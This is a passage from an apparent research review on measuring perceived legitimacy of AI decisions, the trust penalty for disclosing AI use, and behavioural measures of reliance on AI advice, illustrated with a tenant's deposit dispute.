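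The other safeguards did worse than one might expect. In Survey 5, decisions overseen by a professional scored 6.49 points lower than decisions described only as made by a program. But *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) used the same method for government decisions, such as parole and road repairs, and found that human oversight raised perceived legitimacy, most for important decisions. People may want different things from a government than from a company, or the phrase "hired a professional to oversee" may have sounded like a weak check.

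A single slider doesn't show what people meant by "legitimate", so it can't settle questions like this. Someone who rates a race-based hiring decision at −80 may think it illegal, unfair, or a bad way to find staff. The effect of importance is ambiguous too. In the insurance vignettes, the program decided which claims to pay by predicting how likely the customer was to fight. Many people would object to that even if the sums were tiny, so some of the −47.20 may come from that objection rather than from importance.

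### Several components

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, used five questions to measure perceived legitimacy. They studied whom Facebook users would accept to decide which posts to take down, comparing paid contractors, algorithms, panels of experts, and juries of ordinary users.

They based most of their questions on the political scientist James Gibson's work on support for courts. Gibson distinguishes support for a particular ruling from "diffuse support", a store of goodwill that helps people put up with rulings they dislike. Pan and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 5, then added up the answers:

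- They were satisfied with the way the process had handled this decision.
- The process can be trusted.
- The process can be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using it to make moderation decisions.
- It should be the authority making moderation decisions.

The last two are closest to legitimacy as a right to decide, as distinct from trust.

To find posts that people disagree about, Pan and colleagues collected 58 that might break Facebook's rules on violence, hate speech or misinformation, asked 56 people which ones should be removed, and kept nine that had mostly split opinion. Then 93 other Facebook users each saw four decisions, one from each process. For each decision, the software randomly chose the post and whether the process had removed it or left it up.

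Total scores could range from 5 to 25, and expert panels scored 1.81 points above algorithms and 1.68 above juries. The differences between contractors and the other three were too small to rule out chance. Pan and colleagues had expected juries to beat experts because juries are more democratic, but many participants worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs or that nobody would vet them properly.

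Agreement with the decision mattered much more. The total differed by about 7.4 points between people whose own view of the post directly opposed the decision and people whose view fully matched it, roughly four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in the scores.

Pan and colleagues also analysed each question separately and found a consistent pattern, so the result was not due solely to the question about satisfaction, even though people are rarely satisfied with a decision they think is wrong. The timing may have contributed. Diffuse support is supposed to survive an unwelcome ruling, but participants answered right after reading one, with the post fresh in their minds. The effect of agreement might be weaker in a survey about the four processes in general.

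The five answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, but people can still see differences between the components that a summed score hides. At the end, participants picked the most and least impartial process and the most and least trusted one. About half (51%) called the algorithm the most impartial, but only 30% trusted it most, and 34% trusted it least, often because they thought it lacked human understanding or performed badly.

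The statement about trust also makes it harder to test whether legitimacy affects trust. A legitimacy score that includes "can be trusted" will correlate with a trust scale even if the two attitudes are otherwise unrelated. A researcher could leave that statement out and use the other four.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Political scientists who study the European Union often divide legitimacy into three parts: input legitimacy (whether citizens have a say), throughput legitimacy (whether the procedure is fair and open) and output legitimacy (whether the results are good). Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, measured all three in an experiment with 1,205 people in Germany, who read about how a region chooses sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed sites using geographical data and information about local acceptance.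 In the other, a council of citizens proposed them. A regional authority made the final decision in both.

Participants rated statements from 1 to 5. The statements on input legitimacy included "People like me could influence the decision-making process". For throughput legitimacy, participants said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Lünich and colleagues split output legitimacy into goal attainment and favourability. Goal attainment covered questions such as whether the process would help to secure the energy supply. Favourability meant whether people accepted the decision, agreed with it and were satisfied with it.

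The version with AI scored 0.23 points lower on input legitimacy, at about 2.8 compared with 3.0. The other scores did not detectably differ. Some versions also quoted a German minister describing energy as a weapon, but this national security framing did not make AI more or less acceptable.

The lower input score may be due to the comparison rather than to AI, because the version without AI had a citizens' council, which ordinary planning procedures usually lack. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the gap might be smaller in a comparison between AI and a conventional planning office.

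Two of the three authors, Lünich and Starke, had used very similar questions in a 2020 experiment with a cleaner comparison. They showed 572 people in Germany the same pie chart of the EU budget and varied only who had drawn up the budget: politicians, an AI system, or politicians choosing from an AI system's suggestions. The table shows how the two arrangements with AI scored relative to politicians alone, again on five-point scales.

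| Part of legitimacy | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput | −0.35 | no clear difference |
| Goal attainment | −0.22 | no clear difference |
| Favourability | −0.35 | no clear difference |

With a single slider, the mixed arrangement might have looked slightly worse than politicians alone, without any indication why. On the separate scales, people rated it just as fair and effective but thought it gave citizens less of a say. Public consultation could help with that, whereas better explanations of how the AI works might do little. Even politicians scored only 1.90 for input legitimacy, though, so the AI arrangements were being compared with an institution that people already thought gave them little say.

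The boundaries between the parts of legitimacy are not always clear. Rating the process "satisfactory" counts towards throughput legitimacy and being satisfied with the decision counts towards output legitimacy, but some respondents will not notice the difference. Including "fair" in the throughput score is a bigger problem, because the score then cannot be used in a test like Tyler's, which needs separate measures of fairness and legitimacy.

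Some researchers draw conclusions about legitimacy from measures of other things. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, argue that AI in public services may threaten democratic legitimacy. In a UK experiment, they measured trust in government and people's sense of control. Descriptions of AI making services more efficient raised trust but lowered perceived control. Efficient AI would therefore seem to strengthen legitimacy if researchers inferred it from trust, but to weaken it if they inferred it from perceived control.

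### Separating the process from the outcome

People tend to call a decision legitimate when they agree with it or benefit from it, an effect that researchers call outcome favourability. It explains the low ratings for bad outcomes in Martin and Waldman's surveys and the 7.4 points in the moderation experiment. The wind power experiment also shows signs of it. People who liked wind power gave higher scores on all four measures, and the standardised link was much stronger for favourability (0.63) and throughput (0.41) than for input (0.13). People's views of the procedure's fairness were therefore related to whether they wanted the turbines, but their attitudes were not randomised, so something else could explain the link.

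If people rate an AI system as more legitimate when it rules in their favour, whether that is a flaw in the measurement depends on the definition of legitimacy. A tenant who accepts a tribunal's AI system because it rules in her favour grants it what Suchman calls pragmatic legitimacy, which is based on self-interest. Tyler asks whether she would accept a ruling against her, and researchers cannot tell this from a study that mixes winners and losers without recording who won.

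One way to separate perceived legitimacy from agreement with a decision is to randomise the outcome and record what people wanted. Pan and colleagues randomised whether each post stayed up, so the expert panels did not systematically make more popular decisions than the algorithms. Agreement therefore cannot explain why people rated the panels as more legitimate. The design also shows how much agreement affects perceived legitimacy compared with the decision process.

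Researchers can also keep the outcome the same for everyone. In the EU budget experiment, people were less willing to accept and agree with the same budget if an AI system had drawn it up. People's view of the process can therefore also affect their view of the result, so a question such as "I agree with the decision" does not measure outcome favourability alone.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured perceived legitimacy only among people on the losing side of a decision. Its 181 participants voted on three workplace policies, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then learned that the decision had gone against them. Some had first explored a chart of other participants, with recordings and summaries of the experiences behind their opinions, which an AI interviewer had collected. Those who used the chart rated the process as more legitimate.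 Everyone had lost, so a more welcome outcome cannot explain the difference. The study did not test how the chart would affect people who had won.

Researchers can also ask people about a decision process before it produces an outcome. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of hiring systems and asked which one they would rather have evaluate them, without telling them whether they would get the job. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), whether applicants could appeal to a human, and other features.

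This allowed Wang and colleagues to test why people value an appeal. If people want it only to correct mistakes, it should matter more to them in a system that makes more mistakes. Offering an appeal raised the chance that people chose a system by 15.6 percentage points on average, and this effect changed by no more than about three points as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%. For comparison, cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the chance by 28.5 points. This suggests that people value appeals for reasons beyond correcting errors. However, the descriptions did not include how often appeals succeed, and even the best system made a fair number of mistakes.

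The job seekers' choices are also not quite judgments of legitimacy. Wang and colleagues asked which system people preferred and how acceptable they found each one. An applicant may prefer a system that allows appeals and still believe that an employer is entitled to use one that doesn't. A researcher would have to ask applicants whether they think the employer has the right to decide this way.

### Rating a chatbot's answer

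Researchers rarely, if ever, ask users to rate the legitimacy of a chatbot's answer. They usually ask about accuracy and trust. In a typical experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 5,151 American adults looked at a conversation with a chatbot and rated how accurate the response was, whether it contained enough information and how much they trusted the chatbot. In a survey for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), people rated their trust in chatbots, experts, search engines and other sources on legal matters and five other topics. Researchers could use the same comparison to ask which of these sources are proper places to take a legal question.

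Most work on authority and legitimacy in language models does not address the perceived legitimacy of AI-generated outputs. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them, not how users judge the models' authority. Experiments on disclosure, such as *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, concern whether it is legitimate for people to use AI in their work.

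A few studies come closer to measuring perceived legitimacy. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users judged how language models answered or refused requests, and their ratings of ethical appropriateness were distinct from their emotional reactions. This suggests that people can judge whether a reply was proper separately from how it made them feel. But a reply can be ethically harmless and still come from a source that should not be giving it, such as a chatbot that correctly tells a tenant she has lost her case.

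People may also rate AI-written text differently from the practice of using AI to write it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes two studies of AI in public deliberation. In one, Google DeepMind used a language model to write statements that groups with differing opinions could support, and people rated these as fairer, clearer and more informative than statements by human mediators. In the other, 1,850 Germans considered AI assistance in deliberation without seeing anything the AI had written, and were less willing to take part. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but a question about "AI legal advice" in general may get much less favorable answers than a question about a helpful letter to a landlord.

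Researchers could adapt some existing questions to chatbots, as in the table below.

| Existing question | Version for the tenant | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| The process should be the authority making decisions (Pan and colleagues) | "A chatbot is a proper source for an answer to this question." | She may say yes only because it is free |
| Facebook should keep using the process (Pan and colleagues) | "Chatbots should go on answering questions like this one." | It concerns the practice, not this answer |
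| The process was appropriate (Lünich and colleagues) | "It was appropriate for a chatbot to give this answer." | She may take "appropriate" to mean "correct" |

Martin and Waldman's slider would probably work badly here, because many people would take "This answer is legitimate" to mean that it is genuine or true. The questions about input legitimacy are also hard to apply, since nobody expects citizens to have a say in an answer about one tenant's deposit. The PT-LLM-8 from Yankouskaya and colleagues cannot measure legitimacy separately, because its items on fairness and compliance with the law count towards the same total as accuracy.

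All of these questions are about the respondent's own opinion, but Suchman defines legitimacy by the norms of a group. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), an experiment on economic games, offers a way to measure such norms. Participants rated how socially appropriate a language model's possible choices were, and could earn a £0.50 bonus for picking the answer that most others picked. A tenant answering this way would report what she thinks people in general consider proper, which may differ from her own view.

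To separate legitimacy from outcome favourability, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the tenants that the landlord must return the deposit and the other half that he may keep it. They would also need to ask about accuracy and trust separately, and to vary something that doesn't affect the answer's accuracy, such as whether a landlords' association runs the chatbot. If tenants rated the answer as equally accurate but less proper when the association ran the chatbot, the legitimacy questions would be measuring something other than perceived accuracy. If legitimacy ratings only rose and fell with perceived accuracy, they would add little to an ordinary trust questionnaire.

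## How perceived legitimacy affects trust when AI use is revealed

Most of the evidence on whether perceived legitimacy affects trust comes from experiments in which people learn that someone used AI in their own work. These experiments usually measure trust in that person, not in the AI or what it wrote. For example, if an adviser at a housing charity tells a tenant that ChatGPT drafted the letter to the landlord, the tenant may trust the adviser less but still think the letter is good.

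### The penalty for disclosing AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently put less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. The disclosers included supervisors, professors, analysts, designers and investment funds. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that over 5,000 people took part and gives some of the effects: students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he graded with AI, investors trusted firms 18% less when their ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

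According to Glessmer's (2025) summary of the grading experiment paper, students also trusted the professor less when he used AI than when he used a teaching assistant. Handing the work to someone else therefore doesn't fully explain their lower trust.

The penalty was about the same whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not people already knew about the AI. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI only did the proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result, didn't remove it. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. But it was no smaller among people who often used AI themselves, according to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* by Schilke and Reimann. Keeping quiet is risky too, because trust fell furthest when a third party exposed the AI use.

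Schilke and Reimann attribute the trust penalty to a loss of perceived legitimacy. People expect a professional to do the work personally, so they see the use of AI as improper, and disclosure draws their attention to it. Three of the experiments support this explanation. It also fits Glessmer's report that people trusted a person who used AI even less than an AI system that did the same task alone, since an AI system working alone doesn't break any expectation that a person will do the job. A rival explanation, algorithm aversion, is that people are reluctant to depend on algorithms because they make mistakes. That would not explain Glessmer's result, since a person can at least check the AI's work.

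This ranking may not hold for every job. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 1,183 people who preferred a human doctor to a doctor assisted by AI, but preferred either to AI alone. The study measured preference, not trust, but patients may also find it more proper for a doctor to use AI than students do for a professor.

### Turning legitimacy into three judgments

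In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann investigated what people find illegitimate about using AI at work. They started from Suchman's cognitive, pragmatic and moral legitimacy and chose a more specific judgment to represent each:

- Typicality represents cognitive legitimacy. It is how normal someone's way of working seems.
- Commitment represents pragmatic legitimacy. It is how dedicated someone seems to their job, which matters to anyone who depends on their work.
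- Authenticity represents moral legitimacy. It is how sincere someone seems, and whether their work reflects their own judgment.

They decided against using competence to measure pragmatic legitimacy because AI use could suggest either that someone has become more capable or that they cannot manage without help. They do not claim that the same three judgments would suit other settings.

To check these choices, they recruited 130 Americans for written interviews. Participants imagined that an acquaintance, a human resources manager, told them she had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate then read a short definition of each form of legitimacy and wrote about how she might have violated it. ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 10 for how much it concerned typicality, commitment and authenticity, and Schilke and Reimann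 reviewed the scores. The table shows the average scores.

| Question | Typicality | Commitment | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive legitimacy | 5.63 | 3.36 | 3.01 |
| Pragmatic legitimacy | 2.28 | 6.80 | 2.30 |
| Moral legitimacy | 2.13 | 3.33 | 7.89 |

Participants raised the expected concern about each form of legitimacy, but the questions made this likely. The definition of cognitive legitimacy mentioned "common practice", and one participant replied, "It isn't something that is common practice." The definition of moral legitimacy included being sincere. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they gave up some spontaneity and suggest collecting unprompted reactions in future. The interviews show that people can express their objections in these terms, but not that they would do so unprompted. The interviews also leave out the 54 people who had no objection.

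### The dismissal letter experiment

The next study was an experiment in which 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing one of their coworkers. Half, chosen at random, saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. The others saw a loading wheel with no mention of AI. Everyone then rated the director's typicality, authenticity and commitment, and answered four questions about trust, such as whether they would be comfortable giving him a task that was critical to them without being able to monitor him.

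Trust averaged 2.38 with disclosure and 2.81 without, a difference of 0.43. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the ratings, about 0.945, gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.46, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, roughly 0.04 to 0.82 based on the published statistics. The true difference could therefore be almost zero or about twice the estimate.

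A dismissal letter may also be an unusually bad thing to write with ChatGPT, since many people think a boss owes an employee some personal effort when firing them. The director might lose less trust by using AI for a delivery schedule.

### What mediation analysis adds

The difference of 0.43 shows that disclosure lowered trust, but not why. Schilke and Reimann used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect went through each of the three judgments. A mediator is a variable through which one thing is supposed to affect another. The analysis estimates three quantities:

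- a is how much disclosure changes the mediator.
- b is how much trust rises with each extra point on the mediator, among people who saw the same version of the letter.
- c′ is the direct effect, meaning how much disclosure changes trust among people who gave the mediator the same rating.

The product a × b is the indirect effect, and the two effects add up to the total:

total effect = c′ + a × b

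Suppose disclosure lowered ratings of commitment by 0.9 points and each point of commitment was associated with 0.7 points more trust. The indirect effect would be −0.9 × 0.7 = −0.63. The two inputs are invented, but Schilke and Reimann did find an indirect effect of −0.63 for commitment. The table shows their results for each mediator analysed separately. The direct effects in the last column are calculated from the formula, using a total effect of −0.43.

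| Mediator | Indirect effect | 95% confidence interval | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | −0.37 | −0.61 to −0.16 | −0.06 |
| Authenticity | −0.52 | −0.77 to −0.27 | +0.09 |
| Commitment | −0.63 | −0.89 to −0.37 | +0.20 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping. Software drew 5,000 new samples from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the indirect effect for each one. None of the intervals includes zero.

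The indirect effects of authenticity and commitment are each larger than the total effect. This is possible because the direct effect can have the opposite sign. For commitment, an indirect effect of −0.63 and a direct effect of 0.20 add up to a total of −0.43. Among people who thought the director equally committed, those who knew about ChatGPT trusted him an estimated 0.20 points more. Perhaps people trusted him somewhat more for being honest, but lost more trust because he seemed less committed. The 0.20 could easily be due to chance, though. The total effect might be anywhere from about −0.82 to −0.04, so the data are also compatible with a total of −0.63 and no direct effect.

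Adding up the three indirect effects would also be a mistake. Their sum is −1.52, more than three times the total effect. Each analysis leaves out the other two mediators, so if people who found the director uncommitted also tended to find him insincere, the sum counts the same loss of trust more than once.

### Why the order of the judgments is uncertain

Schilke and Reimann think people make these judgments in sequence. People quickly notice that using AI is unusual, which prompts them to think harder about whether the person who used it is committed and authentic, and the answers affect their trust. The data fit this model. When the analysis included all three mediators together, typicality had almost no link with trust (0.02 points of trust per point of typicality), which they take as a sign that typicality affects trust through commitment and authenticity.

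However, other causal orders could produce similar data. Chance decided who saw the disclosure, so the experiment can show that disclosure lowered trust and each of the three ratings. But nobody randomly assigned participants to think that the director was committed. The link between commitment and trust is therefore only a correlation, with at least two other possible explanations:

- Trust could affect perceived commitment. Someone who no longer trusts the director may conclude that he doesn't care about his job.
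- A general dislike of the director could affect both. Someone who found the letter cold may have given him low ratings on everything.

Either could make a × b large even if changing perceived commitment would not affect trust. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they have not established the order of the mediators. They repeated the experiment and got similar results, but the replication has the same weakness because it used the same design.

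A stronger test would change the mediators directly. Researchers could tell some participants that most managers draft such letters with ChatGPT, which should raise typicality, and tell others that the director spent an hour revising the draft, which should raise perceived commitment. If the penalty for disclosure shrank in either group, that would be much stronger evidence that the corresponding judgment affects trust.

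The three judgments may also not capture legitimacy well. Participants rated how typical, committed and authentic the director was, not whether it was proper to use ChatGPT for a dismissal letter. Authenticity is also close to integrity, which Mayer and colleagues treat as part of trustworthiness. In the replication, the three judgments were statistically distinct from ability, benevolence and integrity, so they do not simply measure trustworthiness. But a direct question about propriety would have tested the role of legitimacy more clearly.

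### Judging the text instead of the person

Other studies ask people to judge a text whose source is either hidden or labelled. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024), 75 lawyers and law students judged two short documents in which a tenant acknowledges owing rent. People had written both, but each participant saw one labelled "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted". The labels were swapped for about half the participants.

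On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the documents' correctness 4.69 on average with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Language quality averaged 4.55 with the human label and 3.97 with the AI label. The texts were the same under both labels, so their quality cannot explain the gap. Participants' complaints were mostly about matters of taste, such as style and structure, and nobody denied that the documents met the legal requirements. 93% of participants thought such documents could be fully automated.

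Since every document had a label, the study cannot show whether the AI label lowered the scores or the human label raised them. Schneiders and colleagues, by contrast, included a group who saw no labels. They asked lay people in the UK to read 18 short pieces of legal advice, half by ChatGPT and half by lawyers, on questions such as whether a landlord could evict a tenant for keeping a dog. Participants rated each piece separately, from 1 to 9, on how confident they would feel acting on it.

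| Condition | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, repeated with new people | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source labelled | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', a result that held in the second experiment. When the advice was labelled with its source, there was no clear difference. The group of 50 who saw labels rated the lawyers' advice 0.56 points higher than the group of 50 who didn't, and ChatGPT's advice 0.19 points higher. The labels therefore seem to have narrowed the gap by raising the lawyers' ratings rather than lowering ChatGPT's. However, the statistical evidence that labels changed the gap is fairly weak (p = 0.04).

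Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt they ought to trust a lawyer more than an algorithm. This would be close to an effect of perceived legitimacy, because a lawyer is a socially accepted source of legal advice. But the experiment did not measure whether participants considered either source proper, and they might also have inferred from the label that the lawyer's advice was more likely to be right.

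Some people in the group without labels may also have suspected which advice came from ChatGPT. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed who had written each text. Given one text of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be written by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Nobody checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's or the lawyers' advice, so the preference for ChatGPT's does not show that it was better. ChatGPT's answers were shorter on average (124 words, against 170 for the lawyers') and harder to read, and participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. Lawyers also rarely give advice in a single paragraph.

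Experts can also prefer AI answers when they don't know the source. In research described by Stanford University (2026), law professors judged answers to questions that students might ask about contract law. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12% of the answers by other professors. According to Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat*, the professors judging the answers did not know which ones came from AI. This is consistent with the lower scores that Harasta and colleagues found for documents with an AI label, because the law professors compared different texts without labels, while the lawyers and law students in Harasta's study judged the same texts with different labels.

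A similar difference appears in medicine. Glessmer quotes a study in which people rated AI-generated medical answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, but trusted answers more when they were attributed to doctors.

Studies that hide the source of a text measure how people respond to the writing alone, while studies that label the source measure how they respond to both together. A tenant who asks a chatbot about her deposit knows where the answer came from, so studies with labelled sources are more relevant to her. Her landlord may not know that the chatbot wrote the letter she sends, so studies with hidden sources are more relevant there.

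### How much to disclose

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested how much detail about AI use news readers should get. ChatGPT had edited or largely written all the articles. Participants first read four articles without any notice about AI. They then read eight more, with a one-line notice for one group and a detailed notice for the other. The detailed notice described what the AI had done, said that people had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

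Participants rated how fair, unbiased and accurate each article was, and the three ratings added up to a maximum of 15 points. They could also ask to see an article's source and say whether they would subscribe to the fictional news outlet.

| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
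| Asked to see the source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line notice did not reduce trust, and the detailed one clearly reduced it only for lifestyle articles. The fall in subscriptions was statistically clear only when the detailed notice said AI had written most of the article. Still, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis preferred the detailed notice, often because it seemed more transparent. Participants cited interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for asking to see the source, so these requests are hard to interpret as distrust.

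Everyone in the study read the articles without a notice first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the differences from that condition. The comparison between the two kinds of notice is fairer, but it has fewer than 20 people per group. Prajod and colleagues also excluded six people who had missed or not read a notice. Many ordinary readers would probably skip it too, so the effect on them could be smaller.

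The result for the one-line notice seems to conflict with the 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*. The study may have been too small to detect a penalty, or people may judge an article less harshly than they judge a person who used AI. The AI use may also have seemed typical, since almost all the participants believed that journalists already use AI. In their 2026 paper, Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI use becomes routine. But their earlier experiments found a penalty even when people already knew about the AI use, and among people who often used AI themselves. Familiarity with AI may therefore not be enough to remove the penalty if people still think a person ought to do a particular job.

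## Behavioural measures of reliance

Researchers measure reliance by giving people a decision to make, showing them an AI's recommendation and recording what they choose. Most use tasks with a right answer, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan, so they can also check whether the AI's advice was correct. In the legal advice experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, by contrast, people rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, but none of them had to act on it.

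### The judge-advisor design

Many of these experiments borrow a design from research on how people take advice, which Eckhardt and colleagues trace to *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995). A judge is responsible for the decision, and an advisor recommends an answer. The judge answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. In AI experiments, the participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor.

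*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared participants' predictions before and after they saw an AI's prediction. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read it. They then predicted again and rated their confidence again. Comparing the two ratings can reveal an influence that doesn't change the prediction, for example when someone keeps her answer but becomes much less sure of it.

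In a sequential protocol, people answer before they see the advice, whereas in a concurrent protocol they see it from the start and usually answer only once. Some researchers call these two-step and one-step workflows, as in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025).

In a sequential experiment, the tenant would write down whether she thinks her landlord may keep the deposit before reading the chatbot's reply. In a concurrent one, she would read the question and the reply together. If her final answer matches the chatbot's, only the sequential experiment shows whether she changed her mind or already thought so. But the concurrent experiment is closer to ordinary use, because few people write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot. Eckhardt and colleagues call this a tension between precision and realism.

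Of the 71 studies of reliance in one review, 36 used a sequential protocol and 35 a concurrent one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether reliance was appropriate, of which 20 used a sequential protocol and four a concurrent one, with some using both. Sequential protocols were more common there because several measures of appropriate reliance require participants to answer before they see the AI's output.

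### Agreement and switching

The most common measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all decisions

The switch fraction includes only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / decisions where the first answer differed from the AI's

In a hypothetical sequential experiment, a participant makes 100 decisions, each with two possible answers. She keeps her first answer whenever the AI agrees with it. The table shows the results.

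| First answer and AI's advice | Decisions | Switches | Final answers matching the AI's | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 30 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 24 | 84 | 72 |

Her agreement fraction is 84%. She and the AI initially disagreed in 40 cases and she switched in 24 of them, so her switch fraction is 60%. This figure depends on which cases a study divides by. Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as the percentage of decisions that people change, without limiting it to disagreements. Read that way, hers would be 24%, because she changed 24 of her 100 decisions.

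The agreement fraction makes her look more reliant than she was. In 60 of the 84 matching answers, she had already chosen the same answer as the AI, and she would have scored 60% if she had never read its advice. The two measures are related through the match rate, which is the share of first answers that already match the AI's:

agreement fraction = match rate + (1 − match rate) × switch fraction

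Her agreement fraction is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84, or 84%. Someone with a match rate of 90% who ignored the AI completely would have a higher agreement fraction, 90%, and a switch fraction of zero.

The switch fraction solves that problem, but it doesn't show whether she was wise to switch. Two other people could also switch 24 times on the same 100 cases and get very different results.

| | Switches when the AI was right (of 30) | Switches when the AI was wrong (of 10) | Final answers that are right |
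|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the example | 18 | 6 | 72 |
| More discerning person | 24 | 0 | 84 |
| Less discerning person | 14 | 10 | 64 |

All three have an agreement fraction of 84% and a switch fraction of 60%. To distinguish between them, a researcher has to count helpful and harmful switches separately, as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) do.

Accuracy measures how much people gain from the AI rather than how much they rely on it. Some researchers still use it as a stand-in for reliance, reasoning that people who get more answers right with the AI than without it must have relied on it. The three people differ in accuracy even though they switched equally often. All three started with 60 right answers, and the less discerning person gained only four. In a study that measured only accuracy, this person would seem to have barely used the AI.

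### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the tenant first guesses that her landlord may deduct £40 for repainting. A chatbot suggests £60, and she settles on £55. The chatbot's figure was £20 above hers, and she moved £15 towards it, so the weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75.

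According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and 0.5 means she gave it the same weight as her own estimate. The weight can also fall below 0 or above 1. It would be −0.25 if the tenant lowered her estimate to £35 after reading the reply, and 1.3 if she raised it to £66. Researchers commonly record negative weights as zero, which makes advice look slightly more influential than it was.

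The formula is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the chatbot had suggested £42 and the tenant had moved only from £40 to £44, the weight would be 2. If it had suggested £40, the formula would divide by zero, and the researcher would have to leave the case out. Averages can also mislead, because an average weight of 0.5 could mean that everyone met the advice halfway, or that half the people ignored it and half adopted it.

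Eckhardt and colleagues point out that for decisions with two options, the weight of advice is the same as switching. If the first answer counts as 0 and the AI's as 1, a person who switches has a weight of 1 and a person who doesn't has 0. The average over all disagreements is the switch fraction, which is 0.6 in the example of 100 decisions. The weight of advice therefore has the same limitation as the switch fraction. A weight of 0.75 is good if the landlord may deduct £60, but bad if he may deduct only £40.

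### Hidden answers, abstaining and delegation

All these measures depend partly on what people already know, because people can compare the AI's answer with their own. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Rel-A.I.* by hiding the answer. Participants in a trivia game saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They then chose to rely on the AI or to look up the answer later. Relying on the AI earned points if the hidden answer was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking it up scored zero. The reliance rate is the share of replies that people chose to rely on.

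When a study hides the AI's answer, participants can't agree with it by coincidence, so each choice to rely on it reflects what they expect of the AI. In the published version of their paper, which covers nine studies with 450 participants, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that people relied 10% more on language models for questions involving calculations. Participants may expect computers to be good at arithmetic, since they couldn't have recognised the right answers.

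Unlike players of the game, real users see the answer and can check it, so studying their reliance requires other measures. Looking up an answer later also took no time in the game, whereas the tenant might have to spend an evening reading about housing law. People may therefore rely on AI more in ordinary life than they did in the game.

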